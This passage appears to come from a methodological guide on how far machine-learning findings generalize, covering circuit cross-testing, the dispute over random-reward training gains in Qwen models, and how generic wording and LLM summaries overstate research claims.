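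On a second task, subject–verb agreement, connections specific to one frequency band again helped the other bands 94 to 99 percent as much as their own. The tendency for rare words to produce larger circuits did not recur.

### Why the two studies are compatible

| | Rai and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Number of people or boxes, word order, labels, position of the item | How common the words are |
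| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
| How they found circuits | Scored all connections and kept the top 5 percent | Removed connections one by one |
| Searches per variant | One | Three |
| What they measured | Faithfulness, compared with the variant's own circuit | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition and on the others |

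Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompt, which may require the model to take different steps, while Makou and colleagues changed only the words. The two studies' results agree on their most similar tasks. One of Rai and colleagues' four tasks was continuing a repeated sequence, which is much like Makou and colleagues' copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

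Both studies also suggest that the overlap between two circuits (the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them) is a poor guide to function. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. The median for pairs that failed both ways was lower, at 0.45, but still above the average of 0.37 between frequency bands in the largest Pythia model, whose circuits were largely interchangeable. The studies used different search methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but neither study gives an overlap below which two mechanisms must be different.

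It is a mistake to treat a different-looking circuit as proof of a different mechanism, or a faithful circuit as proof that there is only one mechanism. Researchers can guard against both errors by testing every circuit on every variant.

### Cross-testing Model A

The team behind Model A could apply this as follows:

1. Write variants that keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time, such as the length of the prompt, the order of the names, how common the names are, or letter labels instead of names. Check that the model can still do the task on each variant. GPT-2 small's accuracy fell to 61 percent when Rai and colleagues added a third person, and a circuit that fails on such prompts may just reflect their difficulty.
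2. Search for the important heads separately on each variant, at least three times with fresh prompts, and keep other prompts for testing.
3. Switch off every set of heads on every variant, and compare the effect with that of the variant's own heads.
4. Estimate how far the results vary by chance, both between test prompts and between repeated searches.
5. Add a positive control and calculate the smallest difference that the test could detect.
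6. Publish every result.

Suppose the search on short prompts finds the team's three heads, and the search on long prompts finds five. The table shows how far switching off each set lowers the probability of the right name:

| Heads found on | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 80 points | 20 points |
| Long prompts | 79 points | 55 points |

If the effect varies between prompts of the same length with a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise floor for the 300 long prompts is 1.96 × √2 × 10/√300, or about 1.6 points. The five heads transfer to short prompts, where they fall only 1 point short, but the three heads don't transfer to long prompts, where they fall 35 points short. If repeated searches give similar results, the team could report that its three heads account for much less of the copying on long prompts. It should also switch off random sets of five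 heads, since disabling more heads tends to do more damage whichever heads they are.

Testing the mechanism on an unrelated task is also useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits made of whole components, such as heads, recurred across examples of a task but were not specific to it. If switching off the five heads also ruins Model A's addition, the heads may do something that many tasks need, and their success on every name variant would be weak evidence about how the model copies names.

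The team should publish the whole grid because a summary can hide where the failures came from. Rai and colleagues printed all 817 scores, including 125 outside the range from 0 to 1, so readers can see that the first-position circuit started from 0.80 instead of 0.93 and that a single weak circuit accounted for six of the one-way results.

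## Working out why a result fails to transfer: the case of random rewards

A failed transfer shows that a claim was too broad, but it doesn't show where the claim stops holding, because the same failure can have several causes. Researchers have argued over one such case since June 2025. Training that gave no information about which answers were right made one language model much better at mathematics, while most other models gained little or got worse.

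### Training with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives an answer a reward of 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, a common version of the method, each answer then gets a score relative to the others for the same problem:

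advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Now suppose a coin toss decides each reward. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a 1, so both have an average advantage of zero. One would expect the model to learn nothing useful.

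### Random rewards improve a Qwen model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten models in *Spurious Rewards*. They focused on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, which initially scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 points |
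| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The result did not transfer to other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved very little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models did not clearly improve with the random reward, though they did with every other reward.

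Shao and colleagues argue that the training amplifies habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solved problems by writing a Python program and predicting its output, although it could not run the code. They called this code reasoning, measured how common it was before training, and then made each model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python | Change when made to start with Python |
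|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 points |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 points |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, the paper gives 28.0 percent in one place and 35.0 in another. Only 28.0 fits the overall score of 49.4.)

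Random rewards eventually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contain Python to about 96 percent. Writing more code helps this model because its code is good. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct has no tendency to write code that the rewards could amplify, and OLMo2-7B-SFT has one but writes code badly.

Random rewards could amplify a model's existing habits through clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability, here to 20 percent either way. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never affects it. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Common tokens therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped on average, although some individual runs still improved a lot.

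They also tested the explanation by withholding rewards from any answer that contained Python. As they had predicted, rewarding the right format then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But rewarding wrong answers helped it as much on MATH-500 as before, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Shao and colleagues then tested two published training methods that worked well on Qwen models and found that both often failed on other model families. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families and using random rewards as a control. A method that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points does no better than random rewards do on that model.

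### Had the model seen the test?

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They suggested test contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test's problems or answers. MATH-500 was public long before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on huge amounts of web text. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and let them continue.

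| Test | Model | Reproduced the rest exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Guessing can't explain the first row, because the model had not seen the end of the question. The model's advantage almost disappeared on a test released after it was.

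This shows that the model had memorised much of the test, but not that the memory caused the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested that by training Qwen on newly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Random rewards should help on these unseen problems if Qwen gains because it is good at mathematics, but not if it gains because it remembers the test. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer.

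Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause. Their experiment does not establish this, because it changed the task and the reward as well as the novelty of the problems. Evaluating long arithmetic expressions is a different task from solving competition problems, and the answers have so many decimals that they replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit for close answers. A useful habit that random rewards amplify on competition problems might not help with long arithmetic.

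Shao and colleagues' own paper includes a comparison that avoids some of these differences. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, written after Alibaba had trained the model, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, though, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

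The low starting score may also have exaggerated the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, and that training mostly brought it up to the level it could already reach without the template. Shao and colleagues had similarly found that adding a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin to the prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8 percent, without any training. That was nearly as large as the gain from random rewards.

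### The dispute from December 2025 to October 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected both clipping and contamination as explanations. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and the model often improved more without it. They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math models. With clipping off, random rewards raised a Llama model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 before the run became unstable. The same model also improved with clipping on. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, did not improve as much.

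This is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems. Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their other example of a model that improved, QwQ-32B, is a Qwen model. Shao and colleagues had seen Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improve with random rewards, though more slowly.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from random rewards. If n of a model's G answers are right, then random rewards cost the right answers, on average, this much of the reward advantage they should have had:

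expected loss = n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 3 if either 12 or 4 are right, so the formula doesn't generally give stronger models a smaller loss. The loss equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers. The formula may help explain why training harms some models less than others, but it doesn't explain why any model improves.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the memorized answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. As they trained the model with wrong rewards, its perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues then copied activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced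 the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

These interventions are good evidence that the model retrieves something from those layers, but weaker evidence that it retrieves memorised answers, because Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That criterion would also include problems the model had learned to solve in some other way.

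In the best-controlled comparison, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) used two checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier checkpoint was saved at the end of main training, which used mostly web text, and the later one shortly after the developers switched to selected, more task-focused data. Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write answers to arithmetic problems, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same answers and rewards. They repeated every combination 16 times.

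| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the difference must lie in the model being trained. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this, since the same wrong answers got the same accidental rewards in both cases. Leaked test problems are also unlikely to be the cause, because Mao and colleagues generated the problems themselves. The later checkpoint might still have seen many problems of the same type.

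In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens, so the model had no problems to solve in training. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed it, no run scored above 23 percent. The instruction must have activated an ability the model already had.

### What is still disputed

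Random rewards can improve some models, including at least one outside the Qwen family, but researchers disagree about why. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the proposed explanations are memorised answers, code reasoning and a poor starting prompt, and nobody has shown how much each contributes. It is also unclear whether the gains in OLMo-2 have the same cause.

The role of clipping is unresolved too. Shao and colleagues proposed it as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper. Chen and colleagues then reported contrary results, but Shao and colleagues give clipping as their explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026. Some researchers doubt that the effect is reliable. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning, and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

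*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so many other findings in the field may depend on something peculiar to Qwen.

### Five reasons for a failed transfer

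Each of the possible reasons for the failure in Llama and OLMo2 makes a prediction that the others don't:

| Possible reason | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is noise. | Repeated runs on one model differ as much as runs on different models. | Repeat the training on both models. |
| The training procedure doesn't work on the new model. | Correct rewards don't help it either. | Train the new model with correct rewards. |
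| The first result was an artefact. | The gain disappears in the original model under a fair test. | Retest the original model on new problems, with a good starting prompt. |
| The new model lacks the behaviour. | The habit is absent or unhelpful before training, and prompting for it doesn't help. | Measure the habit, then induce it. |
| A needed condition is missing. | Adding the condition brings the gain back. | Change only that condition, within one model. |

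Noise is a serious possible explanation for a failure to transfer. When Mao and colleagues let the later OLMo-2 checkpoint write its own answers during training, four of eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, and these accounted for most of the average gain of 26.8 points. If half of all runs succeed, a team that tries the model once has a one in two chance of reporting that random rewards don't work on it, and a team that tries three times has a one in eight chance. The average gain also varied across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, ranging from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeding 10 at only three.

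Training with correct rewards serves as a positive control. At the end of OLMo-2's main training, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3, so the procedure worked and the failure was specific to random rewards. Much earlier in OLMo-2's training, correct rewards added 0.4 points and random rewards 0.5. This earlier failure isn't evidence about random rewards in particular, because the model couldn't learn the task from any reward at that stage. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct hardly improved with any reward, perhaps because it had already had this kind of training.

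An artefact is the only one of the five reasons that would be a problem with the original model, so more tests on Llama can't confirm it. The small gains on the 2025 AIME and the high score with placeholder text both suggest that the 21.4-point gain was partly an artefact. If it was entirely an artefact, there would be no effect to transfer, and looking for what Llama lacks would be a mistake.

A missing behaviour and a missing condition are harder to tell apart. Shao and colleagues showed that Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't use code and did much worse when they made it start with Python, which fits a missing behaviour. The random-token experiment is a clear case of a missing condition, because only the instruction changed, not the model. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model can't isolate a condition in this way.

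Several reasons can also apply at once. For example, Llama may lack useful code reasoning, and part of Qwen's gain may come from memorization. It makes sense to repeat the runs and try correct rewards first, because either test may show that there is no specific failure to explain.

### Exceptions added afterwards

Once researchers know which models failed, they can always reword the claim to exclude them. For example, they can change "Random rewards improve mathematical reasoning" to "Random rewards improve mathematical reasoning in models that reason well in code." The new version is certain to fit all the results so far, because researchers wrote it to fit them.

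All sides of this dispute have added exceptions to their explanations. When wrong rewards still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, Shao and colleagues suggested that training might also amplify the model's other good habits, such as avoiding repetition. Yan and colleagues expected no gain on LiveMathBench, which the model had not seen, and attributed the small gain they found to better formatting. Mao and colleagues describe OLMo-2 as entering a stage in which it can improve without correct rewards, although most checkpoints they tested in that stage gained little or got worse.

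Any of these exceptions may be right, but fitting the known results is weak evidence for them. Suppose that one of four model families gains from random rewards, and that a researcher looks for a trait to explain it. A trait that has nothing to do with the gains, and that each family has with probability one half, will match the pattern or its exact opposite in 2 of 16 cases. If the researcher considers ten such traits, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

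1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

The researcher can address this by treating the exception as a new hypothesis and using it to predict results nobody has seen yet. If the researcher picks one trait and uses it to predict the outcome for five new model families, the chance that all five predictions are right is only 1 in 32 if the trait is irrelevant, assuming that gains and failures are equally likely. Shao and colleagues partly did this with their suggestion about repetition. They rewarded models only for not repeating themselves, and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved while others hardly did.

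Mao and colleagues' results can serve as a new test of the older explanations, and none of them does well as a general account:

- **Memorised test answers:** This predicts no gain on newly generated problems, but OLMo-2 gained on them.
- **Strong models:** Chen and colleagues' account favours models that get most answers right. The OLMo-2 checkpoint that gained most started at 13.5 percent.
- **Code reasoning:** Shao and colleagues found no code in the answers of the finished OLMo2-7B, so this probably doesn't explain the gains in its earlier checkpoints.

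Each could still be right about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would make it a claim about one model.

The team behind Model A could face the same temptation. If they found no copying heads in a larger Model B, they might change their title to "Small language models copy names with three heads". Before publishing it, they should predict the results for several small and large models they have never examined, and then test those predictions.

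A similar test could help settle what happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model stays about as accurate on familiar test problems with changed numbers. Researchers could therefore train it with random rewards and test it on MATH-500 problems with new numbers. The gain should disappear if it comes from remembered answers, which would now be wrong, but most of it should remain if it comes from code reasoning. This test would keep the type of problem the same, unlike the switch to long arithmetic.

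## Matching the wording to the evidence

A team can know what it has shown and still publish a sentence that claims more. "Language models copy names with three heads" is too broad because it uses the plural "language models" and the present tense "copy". Papers on circuits often also write "the circuit", or use verbs such as "encodes", "stores" and "controls". The plural and the tense mostly affect a claim's breadth, while "the" and these verbs mostly affect its strength.

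### The plural and the present tense

English has no special form for generic statements. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, point out that "Birds lay eggs", "A cat is a feline" and "The lion is a majestic beast" are generic, but "Birds are singing outside my window" is not. They suggest that people read statements as generic by default, unless something points to particular individuals.

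Changing a plural to a singular doesn't narrow a claim. Readers can still take "A language model copies names with three heads" as a statement about language models in general. "Pythia models copy names with three heads" is also generic, though it covers a smaller group. The sentence stops being generic when it names the system ("Model A") or gives a count ("six of the ten models tested"). To justify a bare plural such as "language models", researchers would need results from a varied sample of models, or a fact about how models work that explains why the untested ones should give the same result.

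Stating a finding in the present tense extends it beyond the test. In an article from UC Santa Cruz (2019), the psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do". The present tense is safer for a trained network than for children, because Model A's parameters stay fixed and it will respond the same way to the same 900 prompts next year. But "Model A copies names with three heads" also covers prompts that the team never tried, so that claim needs tests on varied prompts.

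Generic statements don't specify how many members of a kind they cover. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, give the example "Women give vaginal birth", which few people would dispute although many women never do. A single exception refutes "All women give vaginal birth". They also describe experiments from 2010 in which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman made up an animal called a lorch. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them, but participants given only the sentence guessed that over 90 percent did. There was no such mismatch when the sentence said "most lorches". A writer can therefore defend a generic with fairly weak evidence while readers take it as a nearly universal claim.

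A generic statement may also lead readers to see its category as a natural one. In experiments that Rhodes and colleagues review, children and adults learned about a fictional group called Zarpies. Those who heard "Zarpies love to eat flowers" saw the group's traits as more inborn and more widely shared than did those who heard "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers". If generics about "language models" work the same way, they encourage readers to think of a single natural kind, like bismuth, when the term is closer to "wax", which covers various substances. Rhodes and colleagues don't expect the effect for artefacts such as hammers, though, so it may not extend to software.

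### How common generics are in research papers

In 2019 DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues published an audit of 1,149 papers from 11 psychology journals. They looked for generic statements about the results in titles, abstracts and the short highlights that some journals print, and found at least one in 89 percent of papers. The rate per sentence was lower. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that about 16 percent of the coded sentences in abstracts were generic, compared with 40 percent in highlights.

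The audit found no link between generics and sample size, so readers can't assume that a paper that makes claims about "people" had a larger sample. Papers that described participants' racial background were less likely to use generics.

Later audits found the same habit in other fields. Peters and Lemeire (2023) found that around 70 percent of 170 experimental philosophy papers contained generic statements about their findings. Clelland and Haigh cite a 2024 audit by Peters and others as evidence that health researchers often overgeneralise too.

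Conventions for wording results differ a great deal between journals. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, classified 200 abstracts by whether they stated a result as a generic, in the present tense, or as a recommendation. Only 20 of the 100 abstracts from medical journals did, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense and still publish important findings.

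### What readers take from the wording

DeJesus and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,578 readers. Some summaries were generic, such as "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment". Others were more specific, using "some people", the past tense "were" and "under certain circumstances". Readers judged the generic versions more important. The wording also affected how widely readers thought the findings applied, but only under some conditions.

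Clelland and Haigh used 18 real health headlines to test which of these changes matters. Each of 101 adults read six in the original generic form, six in the past tense and six with "some" added, then estimated what percentage of the group would benefit.

| Form of headline | Importance (0 to 7) | Estimated share who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "Therapy helps patients" | 5.43 | 54.2% |
| "Therapy helped patients" | 5.54 | 55.0% |
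| "Therapy helps some patients" | 5.27 | 50.0% |

Changing the tense made no significant difference, but using "some" lowered the estimate by about 4 points. Readers also guessed that studies with generic headlines had tested more people than those with "some" in the headline, a guess that the audit of psychology papers does not support.

These effects are small, and 54 percent is far below the 90 percent that people inferred about lorches. Readers know that treatments don't work for everyone, but all they know about lorches is what the experimenter tells them. Most people's knowledge of attention heads is probably closer to their knowledge of lorches, so generics might mislead them more than health headlines do.

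*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison across audiences. It compared ratings from 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 50 sets of responses from each model. All rated 18 research conclusions on a five-point scale from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests").

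The past tense lowered the rating by an average of 0.36 points across all groups, and hedges lowered it by 0.30. The past tense also made a conclusion very slightly more credible, whereas hedges made it less credible. A writer who fears that careful wording will sound unconvincing can therefore use the past tense, apparently without losing credibility.

The past tense may do little for lay readers, though. Much of its average effect came from the experts, and laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply broadly. DeJesus and colleagues similarly found that changing the tense affected perceived importance when readers compared the two versions side by side, but not in four experiments without that comparison. "Three heads copied names in language models" is therefore a weak correction, and the team should name Model A and the prompts. These experiments didn't test such specific limits,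 so they don't show how much naming them would help.

### Do experts supply the missing limits?

Generics are defensible because they tolerate exceptions. A title about "language models" doesn't imply that every model behaves alike. Expert readers also know that every study has a limited sample, and can supply limits that the title leaves out.

The first point is correct about the grammar, but it makes the claim hard to test. If neither a model that uses one head nor a model that uses ten would refute "Language models copy names with three heads", it is unclear what would. The team would have to say what share of models the title covers before anyone could check it.

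Peters and colleagues tested the second point. Psychologists rated generic conclusions 0.32 points lower than laypeople did on the scale of how widely they apply, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower, so experts do discount generics. If experts were silently adding the missing limits, stating those limits should change their ratings less than laypeople's. But changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' by 0.24 points more. Peters and colleagues conclude that experts take generics as broad claims and distrust them. The results for hedges are less clear, because the extra drop was smaller among psychologists and not statistically significant among biomedical researchers.

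Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which the paper takes as a sign that only expertise in the relevant field helps. That may be true, but the study included few of these scientists. Their estimated discount was 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.15, so the true discount could be as large as the psychologists' or zero.

Participants also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Among the humans, 64 percent picked "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6 percent picked the bare generic. This preference held across levels of expertise, so researchers seem to publish a wording that they wouldn't recommend. Journal space and habit may explain some of this. The defence works only if the readers are experts who know how the study was done, and many people who read a title are not.

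### The ladder of causal evidence

To judge a claim's strength, *Position* uses the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this very case if something had been different). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

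| Rung | Question | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does activity in this layer predict whether the model refuses? | "Activity in this layer predicts refusal." | "This layer computes refusal." |
| Intervention | Does changing that activity change how often the model refuses? | "Changing this layer changes the refusal rate on the prompts tested." | "This is the refusal mechanism." |
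| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this prompt if the activity had been different? | "This change would have made the model refuse this prompt." | "The same change would work on other prompts." |

In symbols, let h be the activity in the layer, h′ some other activity, and x₀ one particular prompt. The three questions are about the following quantities:

- Association: P(refusal | h), compared with P(refusal)
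- Intervention: P(refusal | do(h = h′)), compared with P(refusal)
- Counterfactual: the model's response to x₀ if h had been h′

The first two are probabilities over many prompts, and the third is a single outcome. A claim on a higher rung is therefore stronger but not broader, and a counterfactual result for one prompt may not apply to the next.

The experiment on Model A is an intervention, which is on the second rung of the causal ladder, but the claim "Without these heads, Model A would not have answered 'Anna' to this prompt" is a counterfactual, which is on the third.

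The team can run the same prompt with the heads on and off, so it can observe both sides of the counterfactual. Nobody can do this in medicine, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. *Position* calls counterfactual claims about models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too pessimistic for this simple case. The difficulty is defining "without these heads", because the answer may depend on whether the team sets their output to zero or to an average. The team can report how often the answer changed, as long as it states which ablation it used.

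### "The circuit", "encodes", "stores" and "controls"

Each of these words suggests more than researchers have usually tested:

| Word | Typical evidence | What the word adds | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the circuit" | Altering some components changes the behaviour. | No other set of components would do. | "a circuit" |
| "encodes" | A classifier can read a property from the model's activity. | The model uses that information. | "predicts" |
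| "stores" | Altering a layer changes the fact that the model gives. | The fact is located in that layer. | "mediates" |
| "controls" | Adding a direction to the activity shifts the behaviour. | The model itself uses that direction for this purpose. | "adding this direction shifts" |

"The circuit" implies that there is only one. To support that claim, researchers would have to rule out alternatives, and repeated searches of one model can return different circuits that do the same job. Sometimes "the circuit" only means "the circuit we have just described", which is harmless in the middle of a paper but ambiguous in an abstract. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by beginning their subtitle with "a circuit for".

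Claims that a model "encodes" something often come from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's internal activity. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it, and the probe may be relying on something that correlates with plurals, such as longer words. Equally accurate probes can also rely on different directions in the activity. To support the stronger claim that the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activity along the probe's direction and show that the model then treats the noun differently.

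*Position* uses an unnamed paper as its example of the claim that parts of a model "store" a fact. That paper altered a model's internal activity and parameters to locate facts. This method shows that the altered parts affect the answer, but not that they contain the fact, just as cutting a lamp's cord puts out the light without showing that the light was in the cord. Saying "stores" would require evidence that the model can't produce the fact without those parts, and that disabling them leaves other facts intact. Elsewhere, the unnamed paper described the components as "mediating" factual predictions, which is more accurate.

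"Controls" usually describes steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activity and observe, for example, more refusals. *Position*'s coding rules treat "controls" as a counterfactual claim that steering can't support, but its discussion of steering accepts that the method gives control over behaviour. "Adding this direction controls how often the model refuses" seems fair if the effect is reliable. "The model represents honesty along this direction" is a much stronger claim. If the honest examples used to find the direction were also more formal than the dishonest ones, the direction might represent formality. Researchers could check this with honest sentences in casual language and dishonest ones in formal language.

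### A pilot study of 186 claims

In a pilot study, *Position* (February 2026) estimates how often interpretability papers use wording that is too strong for their methods. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim received one rung for its method and another for its wording, and the study then calculated

gap = max(0, rung of the wording − rung of the method)

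Probing is on rung 1, ablation is on rung 2, and the verb "encodes" is on rung 3. The gap is therefore 2 when a paper uses "encodes" to describe a probing result and 1 when it uses the verb to describe an ablation result.

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 percent had a gap, usually of 1. Excusing the 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the" lowered the figure to 47.0 percent. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3 percent of 135 claims) as elsewhere (52.9 percent of 51), so lack of space is probably not the main cause. But with only 51 claims from outside abstracts, the true rates could differ by about 16 points in either direction.

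Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight, and people checked 43 of them against the original papers. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. The study had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement.

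The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 percent depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 41.9 percent when it worked from a fixed prompt. *Position* describes 47 to 54 percent as the robust conclusion, but that range covers only one of the choices that affected the result. "Somewhere between a third and two thirds" would match the evidence better.

The coding rules also affect what a gap means. Hedges did not lower a claim's score, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". This rule was meant to measure what a hurried reader might take away, not what the researchers believed. The rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but *Position*'s checklist for researchers puts it on the bottom one, as a word for association. The rules also treat "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although *Position* explains elsewhere that uniqueness is a separate problem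 from the rungs. If the paper's own documents classify "encodes" inconsistently, many researchers who use the word probably mean no more than "predicts".

*Position* warns against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. One paper it used as an example of overly strong wording reported results that several groups later replicated.

The score also measures strength much more than breadth. *Position* quotes "SAEs struggle to reach baseline" as an example of good wording (SAEs are sparse autoencoders). The verb fits the evidence, so the claim has no gap. But the sentence is a present-tense claim about SAEs in general, and it comes from a study of SAEs for a single model, GPT-2 small. By the same logic, "Switching off three heads makes language models worse at copying names" would score as well as the same sentence about Model A.

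### Qualifiers lost in summaries and news

People who summarise a paper may drop its careful wording. Wilson (2020) observes in *Constraints on generality* that journalists often remove a study's hedges, qualifiers and context. Sometimes these are already missing from the paper. Triunfol and Gouveia (2021) examined 623 papers on Alzheimer's disease that used mice, and found that when a paper's title didn't mention mice, news headlines tended not to mention them either. A title that omits Model A may well have the same effect.

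Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries written by language models with the original texts. They tested ten models, the newest from early 2025, on 200 abstracts and some of the models on 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as overgeneralised if the summary introduced a generic claim, a present-tense result or a recommendation that the original lacked. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

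On the 100 medical abstracts, a simple request for a summary gave these results:

| Text | Share with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
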